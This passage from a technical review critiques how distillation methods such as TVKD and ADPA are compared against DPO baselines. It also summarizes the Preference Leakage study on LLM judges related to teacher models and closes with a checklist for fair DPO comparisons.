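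It is also unclear what the values measure. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes V but not the teacher's probabilities, so training the teacher with DPO doesn't determine V. In the researchers' test, the summed values identified the preferred response in 25.8% of pairs. They count this as a success because log-probabilities identified it in only 19.6%, but random guessing would give 50%. If the 25.8% figure means what it appears to mean, the offset usually lowers a pair's weight, and TVKD may work partly by training less on most pairs.

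TVKD nevertheless outperformed DPO on MT-Bench with Llama 3.2 1B as the student and Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. It scored 3.97 after training on DPO-MIX-7K and 3.98 after HelpSteer2, compared with 3.70 and 3.77 for DPO. Other results suggest that the particular value function matters less than the theory implies. Replacing that function with the gap between the teacher's two highest token probabilities gave 3.90 on DPO-MIX-7K. With a teacher trained only with SFT, TVKD scored 3.73 on HelpSteer2, about the same as DPO.

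Kwon and colleagues tried six values of α and six of β for TVKD. The student did best at α = 0.7 and β = 2, which is 20 times the usual β for DPO. The study doesn't report a DPO baseline with the same six values of β, although it would have been easy to add because setting α to 0 turns TVKD into DPO.

One DPO score in the study greatly exaggerates TVKD's lead. After training on DPO-MIX-7K, DPO averages 35.5 on six standard benchmarks and TVKD averages 41.6. Most of the difference comes from TruthfulQA, where DPO scores 0.6 and most other methods score 28 to 30. The 0.6 looks like an evaluation error. Without TruthfulQA, DPO averages 42.5 and TVKD averages 44.0.

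### The same comparison in two studies

Kwon and colleagues also ran DPO and ADPA themselves, with the same 1-billion-parameter student, teacher and datasets as Gao and colleagues. Comparing the two studies can therefore show how stable a DPO baseline is.

| Dataset | Study | DPO's AlpacaEval win rate against ADPA (%) | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, ADPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-MIX-7K | Gao and colleagues | 33.2 | 3.40 | 3.88 |
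| DPO-MIX-7K | Kwon and colleagues | 47.0 | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| HelpSteer2 | Gao and colleagues | 39.3 | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| HelpSteer2 | Kwon and colleagues | 44.5 | 3.77 | 3.57 |

ADPA's large advantage on DPO-MIX-7K almost disappears in the later study, and on HelpSteer2 the order on MT-Bench reverses. The earlier study used versions of GPT-4 Turbo as judges and the later one used GPT-4o mini, so the scores themselves aren't comparable. The training runs may have differed too. In each study, the developers' own method did best relative to DPO, as one would expect if researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the baselines.

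### Two DPO baselines in one study

A study by Kou and colleagues shows how much a baseline depends on its pairs. In their method, described earlier, the student scores its own samples against a single response from the teacher. They call it positive-unlabelled distillation because it starts by treating only the teacher's response as good (positive), and the student's samples may be good or bad (unlabelled).

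If r_k is the score of sample k minus the score of the teacher's response, the sample gets a weight proportional to

σ(γ r_k) exp( r_k/τ )

The constants γ and τ control how strongly the weights favour the best samples. Training moves the student's relative probabilities for its samples towards these weights, while a KL penalty keeps the student close to the SFT model.

The study tests two versions of DPO. Single-pair DPO takes the teacher's response as chosen and one student response as rejected. The stronger version, AnchorRank-DPO, uses the student's scores to form pairs from the student's own samples. Both need one teacher response per prompt. The tests cover six tasks in writing, mathematics and image understanding, with two students per task, and use a large Qwen model to compare the results with GPT-4o's answers.

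Single-pair DPO had a lower win rate than the student after SFT in 9 of the 12 cases. According to the study's text, all the preference methods improved on SFT, but its table contradicts this. AnchorRank-DPO beat single-pair DPO in all 12 cases, by an average of 12 percentage points, and beat SFT in 11. The researchers' own method was ahead of AnchorRank-DPO by an average of only 2.6 points.

The new method appears to beat single-pair DPO by about 15 points, but most of that gain comes from using better pairs. The weak result for single-pair DPO fits the earlier evidence that students can learn to recognize who wrote a response instead of what makes it good. The results table includes no method in which the teacher judges the student's samples, so it doesn't support the introduction's claim of an advantage over such methods. The comparison is therefore good evidence against one way of building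 pairs, but only weak evidence against DPO.

### When the judge is related to the teacher

Most of these comparisons use a language model as the judge, and that model may share the teacher's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. The two can be the same model, two models from the same family, or a model and another that learned from it. Preference leakage is the resulting inflation of the student's score.

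For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers used SFT to train separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from base models because instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from another model's text. Then they compared the students two at a time, using those students' teachers as judges.

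Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. For each student, the researchers average the win rates from the two judges and calculate how far its own teacher's verdict lies above that average:

( WR(i, i) − AVG_i ) / AVG_i, where AVG_i = ( WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ) / 2

The preference leakage score is the mean of this quantity for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, each student's average win rate is 50% and the score is 20%.

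| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B (%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

These scores are averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. If the two students are otherwise equal, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. That difference is far larger than the differences between most of the methods above.

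There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, possibly because the two models have similar preferences. If so, each would favour both students about equally, and the score would not reflect the bias. A judge may therefore not be independent even if it comes from another company.

Li and colleagues also found that the smallest students showed the most leakage. They suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features that recur in the teacher's text, such as formatting. Leakage was also worse for subjective questions and when more of the training data came from the related model. Leakage is therefore a particular concern in distillation for chat, where students are small and quality is partly subjective.

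The main experiment used SFT on the teacher's text. DPO on the student's own responses doesn't train the student on that text, but the labels still favor responses the teacher prefers. Using the same teacher for every method doesn't necessarily remove the bias from a judge related to that teacher, since a method that passes on more of the teacher's habits could benefit more from it.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the main PAD results. For AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, Gu and colleagues used a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, which is related to their Llama teacher but not to Gemma. PAD's largest leads came with Gemma teachers. The Llama student also scored much higher with a Gemma teacher than with a Llama one, whereas leakage would have favored the Llama teacher.

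### Checklist for a fair DPO baseline

1. **Responses.** Give DPO the same responses as the new method. If the new method trains on the student's own samples, build DPO's pairs from those samples too.
2. **Labels.** Build the pairs from the best scores available to the new method. If these scores are graded, add a version of DPO with soft labels, which separates the value of graded preferences from that of the new loss.
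3. **Starting model.** Start every method from the same student, after the same SFT, and report that student's score. Without it, readers can't tell whether DPO helped a little or did harm.
4. **Tuning budget.** Try as many settings for DPO as for the new method, including β, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and choose between them on separate validation data. If 36 equally good runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them will score about 2 points above average.
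5. **Teacher access.** Count the teacher's responses, judgements and training. If the new method trains the teacher with DPO, include a baseline in which that teacher's implicit reward ranks the student's samples and the student learns from the resulting pairs.
6. **Seeds.** Train each method several times with different random seeds and report the spread. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points.
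7. **Judge.** Use a judge that is unrelated to the teacher and to any model that labelled the data, and repeat the comparison with a second judge from another family. Where answers have a checkable result, as in mathematics and code, report that as well.
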